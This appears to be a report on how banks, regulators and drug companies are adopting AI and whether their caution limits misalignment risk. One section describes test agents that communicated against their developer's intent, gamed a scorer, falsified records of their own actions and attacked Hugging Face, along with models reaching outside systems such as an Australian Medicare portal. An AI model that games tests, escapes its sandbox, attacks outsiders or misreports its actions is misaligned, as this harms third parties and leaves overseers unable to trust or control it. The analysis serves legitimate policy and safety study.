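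Another reader questioned the plan to prepare tools outside government. In a crisis, agencies would still have to adopt those tools through the same layers of approval, procurement and staff training that had slowed them before, which might take as long as building their own. The objection applies strongly to software that has to connect to an agency's records, but less to the standby teams and published test results, which an agency can use without installing anything. Agencies could also approve a tool and rehearse its use before the crisis, though they would then already have begun to adopt AI.

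### Which parts concern misalignment

Much of the case that slow adoption hides problems would hold even if every AI system did exactly what its users wanted. A permit office that receives more applications than it can process lacks capacity, and so does a regulator that cannot audit a model. Staff who have never supervised an agent lack competence, whatever the agent's goals. A supplier shaping a government system to serve its own agenda is closer to misuse than to misalignment. The lag calculation measures what models can do, regardless of whether they are aligned.

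An absence of incidents is most falsely reassuring when the potential problem is misalignment. An agent that misreads decimal points will do so at about the same rate whatever its authority, so even a small pilot should reveal the fault eventually. But an agent bent on closing invoices may have no reason to break certain rules until it can make payments itself. A bank that jumps from an old agent that recommends payments to a new one that makes them would then first see those rules broken at full scale. Earlier adoption would have helped only if the weaker agent had shown the same tendency, or if the bank had used the time to build outside controls.

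Forethought counts AI systems that escape human control among the dangers of careless adoption, and it recommends research on controlling them. One critic doubted that the rest of its advice would help in the extreme case, arguing that once AI is powerful enough to threaten humanity, it hardly matters whether officials use it at work. The author replied that governments have useful things to do before AI reaches that point, and that weaker AI tools could help.

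## The case that the danger lies outside the regulated sectors

The buffer and mask views differ on what a bank does with its years of delay. On the upstream view, the delay matters less than either implies, because it only affects harm that passes through the bank's own decision to use AI. The bank can postpone buying an invoice agent, but not the training of the model behind it, the developer's tests of that model, or the use of similar agents by people who need nobody's approval.

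Narayanan and Kapoor originally placed most of the risk at deployment. People who hold the upstream view reject that starting point, but they needn't conclude that banks should adopt AI faster. They can believe that a bank's caution is good for its customers and also that it does very little about the worst outcomes.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software by giving tens of thousands of agents, some of them running an unreleased model, a set of automatically scored hacking exercises called ExploitGym. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning.

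Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Within hours they could produce the answers to their exercises, but they believed that the scorer also checked how an agent had reached its answer. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. As far as the investigators could tell, the scorer did not check how agents reached their answers, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

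This was misalignment rather than misuse, because nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. The agents pursued a passing score instead of the measurement of hacking skill that OpenAI wanted, much as the invoice agent might pursue closed invoices. Errors also contributed, namely the broken exercises and the agents' false belief about the scorer.

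The figures are approximate because Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and because their data omitted a small part of the activity. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never joined the main discussion. The investigators also left out earlier incidents during training and a later breach of OpenAI's own systems.

No sector's approval process was involved in any of this. These processes start when an organisation wants to use a system or a company wants to sell one for a regulated purpose. OpenAI was testing its own models, and Hugging Face was not a customer trying out the agents that attacked it. The attack would have happened in the same way even if every bank had banned AI agents that summer.

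Other incidents followed the same pattern. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). OpenAI agents had already hijacked a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*.

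The case closest to the regulated sectors happened in Australia, where an OpenAI model got into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the model accessed both public and non-public files, and *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that it may have compromised three other government systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), the model gained access on 18 June, and OpenAI found out in mid-August, while reviewing past training and evaluation runs because of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in an email to a public inbox. The failure affected a public service that had not chosen to use the AI system, and the model could have reached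 the portal however quickly or slowly the agency adopted AI.

### Models that stay inside the company

Developers use their models for work, as well as testing them, before anyone else can buy them. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from Apollo Research, a group that studies AI risk, defines internal deployment as making a model available for use within the company that developed it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. A company may also keep a model for internal use permanently, and its uses can range from helping the legal department to designing the next model.

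Using AI to design its own successors causes the most concern, because people may find it harder to understand or control a model that other models helped to build. Suppose an internal model tends to conceal its mistakes, and it writes some of the tests for the next model. If those tests miss the same tendency in the successor, a bank's validators first encounter the tendency in a finished product and can't see where it came from. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents worked hard to deceive a scorer, though the attack is not evidence that this scenario has occurred. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained some falsified record of the agent's own actions, all on a small scale.

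AI companies may soon keep more of their models internal. More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026), for the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the unreleased models can be safely released. People inside and outside the companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some want to stop training new ones. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models.

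Mills's sources are anonymous, so an outsider can't tell how many employees hold these fears or what the internal tests found. But Anthropic has conceded the main premise of the upstream view on the record. Withholding a model prevents some harm, since a criminal can't rent it and a careless bank can't connect it to a ledger. The developer's own computers are still exposed, though, as is anything the model can reach from them. A bank also can't see a withheld model. The bank's own adoption figures could stay flat for years while far stronger systems did a growing share of its suppliers' work.

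### Whether European law covers testing

California's Senate Bill 53, as Pistillo notes, requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The European Union's AI Act doesn't mention internal use explicitly, and it has two exemptions for research. One covers models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development before a product goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

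Pistillo argues that the Act applies once a company puts a model to work internally, unless the model's only purpose is scientific research, and that it does not cover tests before that point. On this reading, the Act would cover a model that drafts a developer's contracts, but probably not one still going through its first hacking evaluation.

In the summer of 2026, after Pistillo wrote, AI models being tested in closed environments reached other people's computers. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, asked the European Commission how the testing exemption applies to such cases. The Commission answered that internal use, including testing like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough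 for legal certainty". He wants the law updated if the exemption covers escaped models. He also told MLex that the risk "materializes with technological availability" rather than when a company releases a model, which is close to the upstream view.

Regulators may be able to get around the exemption. The Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the escapes could therefore count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Lawyers dispute this because both companies were testing when the incidents happened.

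Enforcement has also been slow compared with events. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily, and that the EU's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month or in January, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. A drug regulator can refuse a medicine before any patient takes it, whereas the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack only afterwards and "from a corporate blog", as Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead on AI, complained to The Next Web.

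The threat of a fine may still make developers more careful with the next test. That protection would come from rules on AI companies, which people who hold the upstream view want regulators to focus on.

### Agents in consumers' hands

Consumers don't have to validate anything before they adopt an agent. Meta launched Muse, a free personal agent, on 8 September (*Introducing Muse*, 2026). The Winnipeg Free Press article *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reports that it can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user. Users can also connect it to their bank accounts and have it pay bills, according to Platformer's *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026).

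CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada, roughly one in forty, had set up accounts about six weeks after the launch. That is quick for an agent, though Meta's social network Threads reached 100 million users in five days. A customer of the cautious bank could set up an agent in an evening and have it pay her bills, while the bank's own agent was in its second year of recommending payments to clerks.

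The figure counts all accounts, including those of people who tried Muse once and forgot it. It doesn't show how many users connected a bank account or how much they let the agent do without asking. Muse could become a counterexample to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that consequential uses spread slowly, but only if many of its users give it consequential work.

Each household also has much less to lose than a bank does, so the risk comes from the number of copies. Suppose a tenth of the 10 million let Muse pay five bills a month, and it gets one bill in 10,000 wrong. That would be 500 wrong payments a month, spread over many banks, none of which had approved the agent. Ordinary mistakes at that rate would soon produce complaints. But a fault that appeared only under particular conditions could show up in many homes on the same day.

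### What cautious institutions can still keep out

A defender of the buffer view can accept all this and still reply that a misaligned system has to reach something valuable before it can do great damage. Much of what people most need to protect sits inside banks, hospitals and government agencies, which already defend it against criminals. An agent that escapes from a test has no password to their systems. Even if it takes over a clerk's account, it gets only the clerk's powers. It still needs a second signature for any payment above £10,000, and a daily cap on total payments limits the loss, provided the clerk's account can't change the cap.

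The Australian breach offers some support. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that the model accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that it reached personal records. The prime minister says it also wrote files to an internal server, which OpenAI's published account did not confirm. Keeping patient records separate from a public statistics server would explain the limited damage. But the model was researching healthcare costs and may never have looked for patient records, so the breach is a weak test of whether that separation would have protected them.

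Defences of this kind limit harm that has to pass through the institution's own systems, such as theft from accounts, altered medical records or a halted benefits payment. They work against an agent the institution bought as well as one that broke in. They help less against a bank customer's own agent, because its payments arrive with the customer's authority. The bank can hold an unusual transfer or ask her to confirm a new payee, but it will let through a plausible payment she never wanted.

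A bank's access rules do nothing for organisations outside its perimeter. An intruder who altered a model on Hugging Face could affect even a careful bank, through a file the bank had reason to trust. The rules also can't stop a misaligned model from corrupting research inside an AI company, or from shaping the model that the bank will buy in two years. And they work only if the intruder can't find a way through, which becomes riskier to rely on as models get better at attacking software.

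Slow adoption also doesn't guarantee strong defences. A bank that hasn't adopted agents has fewer programs with legitimate access to its ledger, so there is less access for a misaligned one to misuse. But if a 1990s payments system caused the delay, that old software may also make an outside attack easier. The reply is therefore mainly an argument for good security, which a fast adopter can also have.

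It is uncertain how long institutions have to improve that security. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If it is, banks and agencies would have to prepare for a more capable intruder without another public failure to learn from.

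## How far banks and insurers have adopted AI

British regulators survey financial firms about how they use AI and how much they let it do without approval. The Bank of England published the latest results, from the fourth such survey, on 26 October in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). It ran the survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat their customers. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), an article on a technology news site, 196 firms replied, including banks, insurers and investment firms. Of these, 105 completed the full survey, which included detailed questions about AI agents.

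### Most firms use AI

The survey found that 86% of firms use AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The regulators caution against comparing these figures directly because the respondents and scope changed. Tech Monitor reports that 118 firms answered in 2024, so the new sample is about two-thirds larger, and some of the apparent growth may reflect who replied. Insurers led the sector in 2024, with 95% already using AI.

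The choice of sample matters even more when surveys include small businesses. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites DSIT's finding that 21% of finance and real estate firms used AI in early 2025, a few months after the regulators published their 75% figure. The plan attributes the gap to size, since larger firms across the economy adopt AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones. A general business survey can count a two-person mortgage broker and a high-street bank as one business each. The regulators' figures are the better guide to safety, because a failure at a large bank or insurer would affect far more people than one at a small broker.

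AI use is also uneven among the firms that answered the regulators. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that almost half of them had ten or fewer AI systems, while the ten heaviest users had 43% of the systems in the survey. A percentage of systems therefore mainly describes a few heavy users, whereas a percentage of firms gives a small insurer as much weight as the largest bank.

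### Little of the AI does critical work

Operations and IT account for about 31% of the systems, up from around 22% in 2024, and no other area exceeds 11%. The most common agents help with office work or write code. Only 16% of the firms that completed the full survey use agents to communicate with customers automatically, though this would rise to 34% if every firm that plans to do so went ahead.

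The regulators also asked firms how material each system was (roughly, how much depends on it). Firms rated about 7% of their systems as high-materiality, compared with 16% in 2024. The number of high-materiality systems still rose, as Wraight notes, but firms added less important ones much faster. The total must have more than doubled for the share to fall so far, though some of that increase comes from the larger sample.

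Generative AI, which produces text, code or images, now makes up 56% of all systems. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up 17% of uses in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The two categories don't match exactly, but the growth is clearly large. High-materiality systems make up only 7% of all systems, so even if all of them used generative AI, at least seven in eight generative systems would be doing work that firms consider less important. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's observation that organisations are slow to use the newest methods for consequential decisions.

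However, firms assign these ratings themselves and can underestimate a system. A bank might class a coding agent as an office tool because it only helps programmers. But if the agent writes part of the bank's payment software, its mistakes could end up in the ledger just as surely as those of an agent that makes payments.

### How a bank validates a model

Banks validated statistical models long before they had AI agents. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how American banks do this.

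Suppose a bank builds a model that estimates how likely mortgage applicants are to default. The bank first enters the model in an inventory and judges its materiality, which depends on the model's purpose and how much business relies on its output. A model that helps decide £2 billion of mortgages needs much closer scrutiny than one that forecasts demand in the staff canteen. Validators then examine the design, and might ask why the developers chose particular inputs or whether the data include a recession. They also review how the model performed on borrowers and years not used to build it.

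A bank normally validates a model before first using it, but it should keep comparing the model's predictions with outcomes afterwards. If the model gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, the bank should expect about 200 defaults. If 300 borrowers default, that is far too many to put down to independent chance events. The standard deviation for independent defaults would be √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 14, so 300 is about seven standard deviations above the prediction. But defaults can also rise together, because a recession hits many borrowers at once. The validators therefore have to work out whether the model was wrong or the economy changed, and the bank may then adjust or rebuild the model.

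This process works only if the bank listens to its validators. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, the people who challenge a model need enough expertise to criticise it, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get it changed. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validation is complete, but should then consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

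Some of this applies to the invoice agent. Validators can run it on thousands of old invoices and compare its recommendations with the correct payments. Under the guidance, good practice for extending a model beyond its original purpose includes considering further analysis of the new use and reviewing the existing controls. A bank would need to do the same before letting the agent make payments instead of only recommending them.

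But an agent takes a series of actions, and an action can be wrong even when the result looks right. An agent that split invoices to avoid a second signature would pass if validators checked only whether each supplier received the correct total. To catch it, they would also have to check whether it had followed the signature rule. A bank validating a mortgage model knows in advance which outcome to compare with the prediction, but to validate an agent, somebody has to think of the rules it might break.

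### Systems the bank did not build

Validation is harder for third-party AI systems, which an outside supplier sells to a firm or runs for it. Suppliers provided 17% of financial firms' AI systems in 2022, 33% in 2024 and 39% in 2026. They now provide 53% of high-materiality systems, the ones used for important work, up from 35% in 2024. The total number of high-materiality systems also rose, so the number from suppliers must have grown by about half or more.

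Firms understand third-party AI less well than their own. While 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI they had built, only 24% reported it for third-party AI. Most (81%) relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. The most common governance difficulty, chosen by 54%, was applying model risk management principles to suppliers' models. About a third cited a lack of transparency as a major constraint on buying AI from outside.

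This gap matters for misalignment because validators could test the invoice agent for a month without learning that its developer had rewarded it for closing invoices quickly. A contract could require the vendor to disclose how it trained the agent, but a vendor that built its product on another company's model might not know everything about that model's training.

Many firms also depend on the same suppliers. The three largest providers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships in the survey. Britain has begun to regulate this dependence by designating Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, which regulators were due to start overseeing on 13 July. The four do not include OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the best-known AI developers. Wraight explains that the oversight is limited to resilience and that financial firms remain responsible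 for their own checks on suppliers. The regime could reduce the risk of an outage that halts many banks at once, but it is poorly suited to finding an AI agent that pursues the wrong aim.

Dependence on critical third parties is a high or severe concern for 40% of responding firms now, and 63% expect it to be one within three years.

### The American change of April 2026

The Federal Reserve issued its guidance on 17 April 2026 as letter SR 26-2, jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC published the guidance as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). It replaced 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the OCC.

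The new guidance on model risk gives banks more freedom. *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a memo from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, compares it with the 2011 version, which called for banks to review each model at least once a year and gave boards of directors specific duties. The new version sets no timetable for validation and describes responsibilities only in general terms. It also defines models more narrowly, and the agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Banks that buy a model should still try to understand it and monitor its results, but the guidance no longer explicitly calls for a contingency plan in case the supplier fails.

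The agencies also left generative and agentic AI out of scope, on the grounds that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The federal guidance still applies to older kinds of AI, so it covers how an American bank should validate a machine-learning model that scores mortgage applicants, but not an agent that pays invoices.

The new guidance excludes agents, which removes a possible benchmark for them but not a binding safeguard. The 2011 guidance was written before generative AI existed and covered only methods with quantitative output, so it was already unclear whether it applied to an agent that reads documents and takes actions. The new guidance is also not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it. The exclusion has a reasonable technical basis, because tests designed for numerical estimates would miss some of the ways an agent can fail.

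The agencies still expect a bank to use its ordinary risk management to control tools outside the guidance, and they can act against violations of law or "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. A bank whose agent lost millions could not defend itself by saying that the guidance excludes agents. But these general duties do little to help the bank's staff decide how many invoices to test, or what evidence would justify letting the agent pay them.

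Britain also relies on general duties. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that the FCA will apply its senior managers regime, which holds bosses responsible for wrongdoing, and its consumer duty, which requires firms to put customers' interests first. The FCA's *The Mills Review* argues that more autonomous AI does not mean regulators should "rush to write rules", and that the FCA's focus on customer outcomes is the right basis for supervising it. Personal responsibility may make executives cautious about giving an agent more power, even where no rule forbids it.

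In April the US federal banking agencies said they would soon issue a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The request would have let banks and others describe what they were doing before the agencies decided on further guidance, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December. Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies, which have excluded agentic AI from their guidance this year.

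Supervisors have nevertheless started to look at agents. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites a June Reuters report that regulators had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). By October, federal and other banking regulators were doing more to contain AI risks, said six people cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

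In the autumn, the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for its own examiners. The framework uses the Trump administration's term "Super Intelligence" for all AI, but applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. Its sixteen components include permitted uses, human oversight, testing and suppliers. Examiners may use it to decide what to look at, and the OCC expects to revise it regularly.

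The framework bases the strength of a bank's controls on what could go wrong. An examiner may classify an agent by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions might be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Under this approach, when the invoice agent starts making payments matters more than when the bank buys it.

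### Autonomy is what lags

Of the 105 British firms that completed the full survey, 80% have deployed agents and another 14% plan to within a year. These firms may be unusually interested in AI, since they chose to answer the longer set of questions. But even if none of the other 91 respondents had deployed agents, 43% of the whole sample would have. The Star reported in December 2025 that the research firm Gartner expected 40% of financial firms to use agents by the end of 2026. The comparison is rough because Gartner's forecast was about all financial firms, but it gives no reason to think British finance is late in trying agents.

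The firms are much more cautious about what agents may do. This table shows roughly what the survey's four levels of autonomy would look like for the invoice agent, with the figures from DIGIT. A firm can appear in more than one row because it may have several agents.

| Level of autonomy | What the invoice agent might do | Share of firms | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports human decisions | Recommend a payment to a clerk | 80% | 84 |
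| Acts within predefined rules | Pay invoices under £500 that match an order | 46% | 48 |
| Acts, but needs approval for certain actions | Handle most invoices and ask before paying a new supplier | 22% | 23 |
| Acts with limited real-time human involvement | Pay any invoice | 2% | 2 |

No more than 9% of firms use agents, or plan to within a year, for any one of the most sensitive activities, such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. The 46% figure must therefore mostly reflect agents that do less risky work within predefined rules. If the bank in the example let its agent pay suppliers, it would be one of the few firms that use agents for such activities.

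Some of the largest financial firms limit their use of AI too. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the firms that don't let AI decide trades by itself. For many years, high-frequency trading programs have bought and sold shares without a person's approval, so the industry's caution seems to be about giving such decisions to newer systems, whose behaviour is harder to specify in advance.

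A June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an American-based non-profit, gave very different results from the British survey. According to CIO Dive, it found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. In the British survey, between 58% and 88% of firms with agents let them do more than support decisions, depending on how far the higher three levels overlap. Even 88% is below 93%, so the two surveys must have reached different firms or defined autonomy differently. A loose definition would include an agent that books meeting rooms without asking. The British figures are more useful because they separate the levels of autonomy and identify some of the actions that could do serious harm.

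The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, reached a similar conclusion in November. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee considers agents' use in systemically important functions limited, and wants safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority. One concern is that many agents could react to the same information and move deposits or investments at once, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond. This could happen even if every agent did what its user intended, so agents that pass every test for misalignment could still contribute to a crisis.

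The Bank of England is also concerned about agents that don't do what people intend. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, notes that recent incidents have shown how difficult it is to align and control agents, both individually and in groups. Some financial firms have already restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts. These restrictions would limit what a customer's own agent could do, including one the firm had never tested.

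The survey shows that autonomy is low, but not that regulation is the reason. The cause will affect how long the caution lasts, because a bank can often give an agent more autonomy by changing its permissions. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that AI is "reshaping finance at speed".

Firms can give their agents little autonomy and still not monitor them closely. Of the full respondents, 94% have firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring. Similar shares reported periodic reviews and tests for data leakage. Firms without these checks may have no record of how often people had to stop an agent.

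## How far drug companies have adopted AI

Drug companies face longer delays than banks. A company with a new medicine must test it in the laboratory, get permission to give it to people, run trials that usually take years, and then convince a regulator that the medicine works and is safe enough to sell. Most of these checks concern the drug, and scrutiny of the AI the company used varies a great deal between stages.

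### Discovery

Drug development begins with discovery, the search for a molecule that acts on a disease. AI models can propose new molecules or predict which existing ones will bind to a particular protein. Companies can use these models without anyone's approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) leaves discovery out of its draft guidance on AI, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). In Europe, most uses of AI in a medicine's life cycle fall outside the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026).

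This freedom makes sense because a bad suggestion at this stage mostly costs the company money. If a model proposes 100 useless molecules, chemists waste some months making and testing them, but no patient takes them.

Regulators don't track how many companies use AI for drug discovery. Most of the available figures come from surveys by firms that sell software or advice to the industry, and those firms benefit when adoption looks high.

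Very few AI-designed drugs have reached late trials, and the number depends on what counts as AI-designed. By the end of 2025, no regulator had approved a drug whose molecule AI had designed. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug owned by Takeda, had reached the large final trials that normally precede approval, but its designers relied heavily on physics simulations, so some people don't count it. Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is a clearer case of AI design and had finished a mid-stage trial. *How Many FDA Submissions Use AI?* (2026), by the industry vendor IntuitionLabs, also lists candidates from Recursion, Iambic and Absci. These are examples rather than a full count.

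### Trial design and recruitment

In the United States, a company must apply to the FDA before it tests a new drug on people, and an ethics board must approve the trial. Most recorded use of AI is at this stage. Companies use it to select patients, predict outcomes and model how the body handles a drug, most often in cancer research.

| Year | Submissions to the FDA's drug centre that mention AI |
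|---|---|
| 2016 | 1 |
| 2018 | 3 |
| 2021 | 132 |
| 2022 | 170 |
| 2024 | 248 (trial applications only) |

An FDA official quoted in Eglovitch (2023), *FDA sees rapid uptick in drug and biologic submissions with AI/ML components*, gave the figures for 2018 and 2022. Another official, in Eglovitch (2025), *FDA officials*, gave the 2024 figure and put the total since 2016 at more than 1,000. According to IntuitionLabs, the centre receives about 1,500 new trial applications each year. If all 248 were among these, about one in six mentioned AI.

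FDA scientists produced the earlier counts by searching their databases for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". This method would miss a company that used AI without writing about it, and would count one that only mentioned it in passing. The counts also don't show how much the submissions depended on AI. In 2021, 128 of the submissions concerned trials and only two were applications to sell a drug, so very little of this AI had yet contributed to the evidence for a final approval.

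Adoption has continued to grow. FDA officials reported in June 2026 that more submissions combine AI with data from ordinary medical care, according to RAPS's *DIA*, and in November the FDA (2026) wrote that companies were adopting AI across nearly all the product areas it regulates. When the agency proposed a pilot programme for AI in early trials, companies and academics asked what the pilot was for and how the FDA would measure success, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*.

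### How the FDA judges a model

The FDA's draft guidance sets out seven steps for deciding whether a model is credible, meaning that evidence justifies trusting it for a particular job. The guidance covers AI that produces information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not AI that only makes a company more efficient, for instance by allocating staff.

First, the company states the question it wants to answer. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose, but some turned out to be at low risk. The company would like to send such participants home, so it asks which participants are at low risk.

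Second, the company defines what the model will do and what other evidence will inform the decision. Here the model predicts each participant's risk from laboratory results and other baseline measurements, and the decision depends only on that prediction.

Third, the company rates the risk by combining two judgements. Model influence is how much the decision relies on the model compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious a wrong decision would be. Both are high for Drug A, and so is the overall risk, because the model's output alone determines who goes home and a person wrongly sent home could die there.

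The FDA rates the risk lower in its other example, in which a factory uses cameras and an AI model to check how full each vial of Drug B is. A wrong volume could lead to a wrong dose, so the consequence of an error is high. But workers also measure a sample of vials from every batch by other means, which makes the model's influence low and the overall risk medium.

In the fourth step, the company plans how to show that the model is credible. For a high-risk model, the FDA may ask what data the developers used, how they trained it and which performance measures they chose. The company should test the model on data it has not seen, perhaps from a different trial. If a person will work with the model, the company should test the two together, because a model that does well alone may do worse if a nurse misreads its output.

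The FDA also wants a confidence interval with every performance estimate. Suppose the test data for Drug A include 50 people who had the reaction, and the model flagged them all. Its true miss rate could still be almost 6%, since a model with a 6% miss rate would flag all 50 about one time in twenty (0.94^50 ≈ 0.045). In a trial where 100 people were prone to the reaction, the model might miss six of them, who would then be sent home.

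The company carries out the plan in the fifth step and writes up the results in the sixth, including any departures from the plan. It may submit this report or keep it for inspectors, depending on what it agrees with the FDA. In the seventh step, the company and the FDA decide whether the model is good enough. If it isn't, the company can gather more data, test more rigorously, change its modelling approach, add safeguards or give up on that use. It can also reduce the model's influence. For Drug A, it might keep everyone for six hours and send home only people with a low predicted risk and a normal blood test.

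The FDA expects drug companies to keep measuring a model's performance while they use it and to retest it after significant changes, just as banks are expected to do with their mortgage models.

This procedure is more specific than what American banks have for their agents. Like the OCC's framework for bank examiners, it rates a model by its use rather than its technology. The FDA may also ask for the loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise, which can reveal that a developer rewarded the wrong thing, as the invoice agent's developer did.

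However, the FDA wants a company that builds on somebody else's model to identify the original training data. A company that rents a commercial language model usually can't, because it doesn't know what the data were. IntuitionLabs notes that the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, raised a similar problem, since outside vendors often develop and maintain the models that drug companies use. The procedure also focuses mainly on accuracy, so it should expose a model that predicts badly, but it includes no specific test for deceptive alignment.

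The guidance is not binding, and the FDA's drug centre still described it as a draft in mid-2026 on its page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. Companies can follow it now or use another approach that satisfies the law. According to RAPS, the Biotechnology Innovation Organization wants the FDA to make models with little or no risk exempt from the plans and reports. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official who worked on AI policy, told PharmaVoice that even the fastest guidance would probably take a year, which is "very slow" for AI.

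On 14 January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published ten joint principles for using AI in drug development (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*). They include keeping AI in line with human and ethical values, matching checks to risk and clearly defining what a model is for (Stephenson Harwood, *FDA and EMA jointly issue guiding principles of good AI practice*). They cover the stages from laboratory studies to monitoring after approval. The law firm McGuireWoods, in *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*, points out that the principles are not formal guidance but expects them to shape both agencies' later rules.

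### The application and its reviewers

After the trials, the company assembles its evidence into an application to sell the drug. It can use AI to write the text without following the FDA's seven steps, provided that this doesn't affect the reliability of the results. If AI analyses the trial data, the steps apply. It is less clear whether they apply when a model drafts a summary and leaves out a sentence about a side effect, because the data are still in the application but a busy reviewer may rely on the summary.

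FDA reviewers may be using AI too. The agency launched Elsa, a generative AI assistant, for its staff in June 2025. The version released in May 2026 can analyse data, generate documents and run custom agents. The FDA has begun connecting it to a platform that combines more than 40 sources of application and submission data. Turow (2026) writes in *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* that the agency is bringing AI into application reviews and inspection planning. The FDA's generic-drug office has a separate tool that helps assess whether a generic is equivalent to the original medicine.

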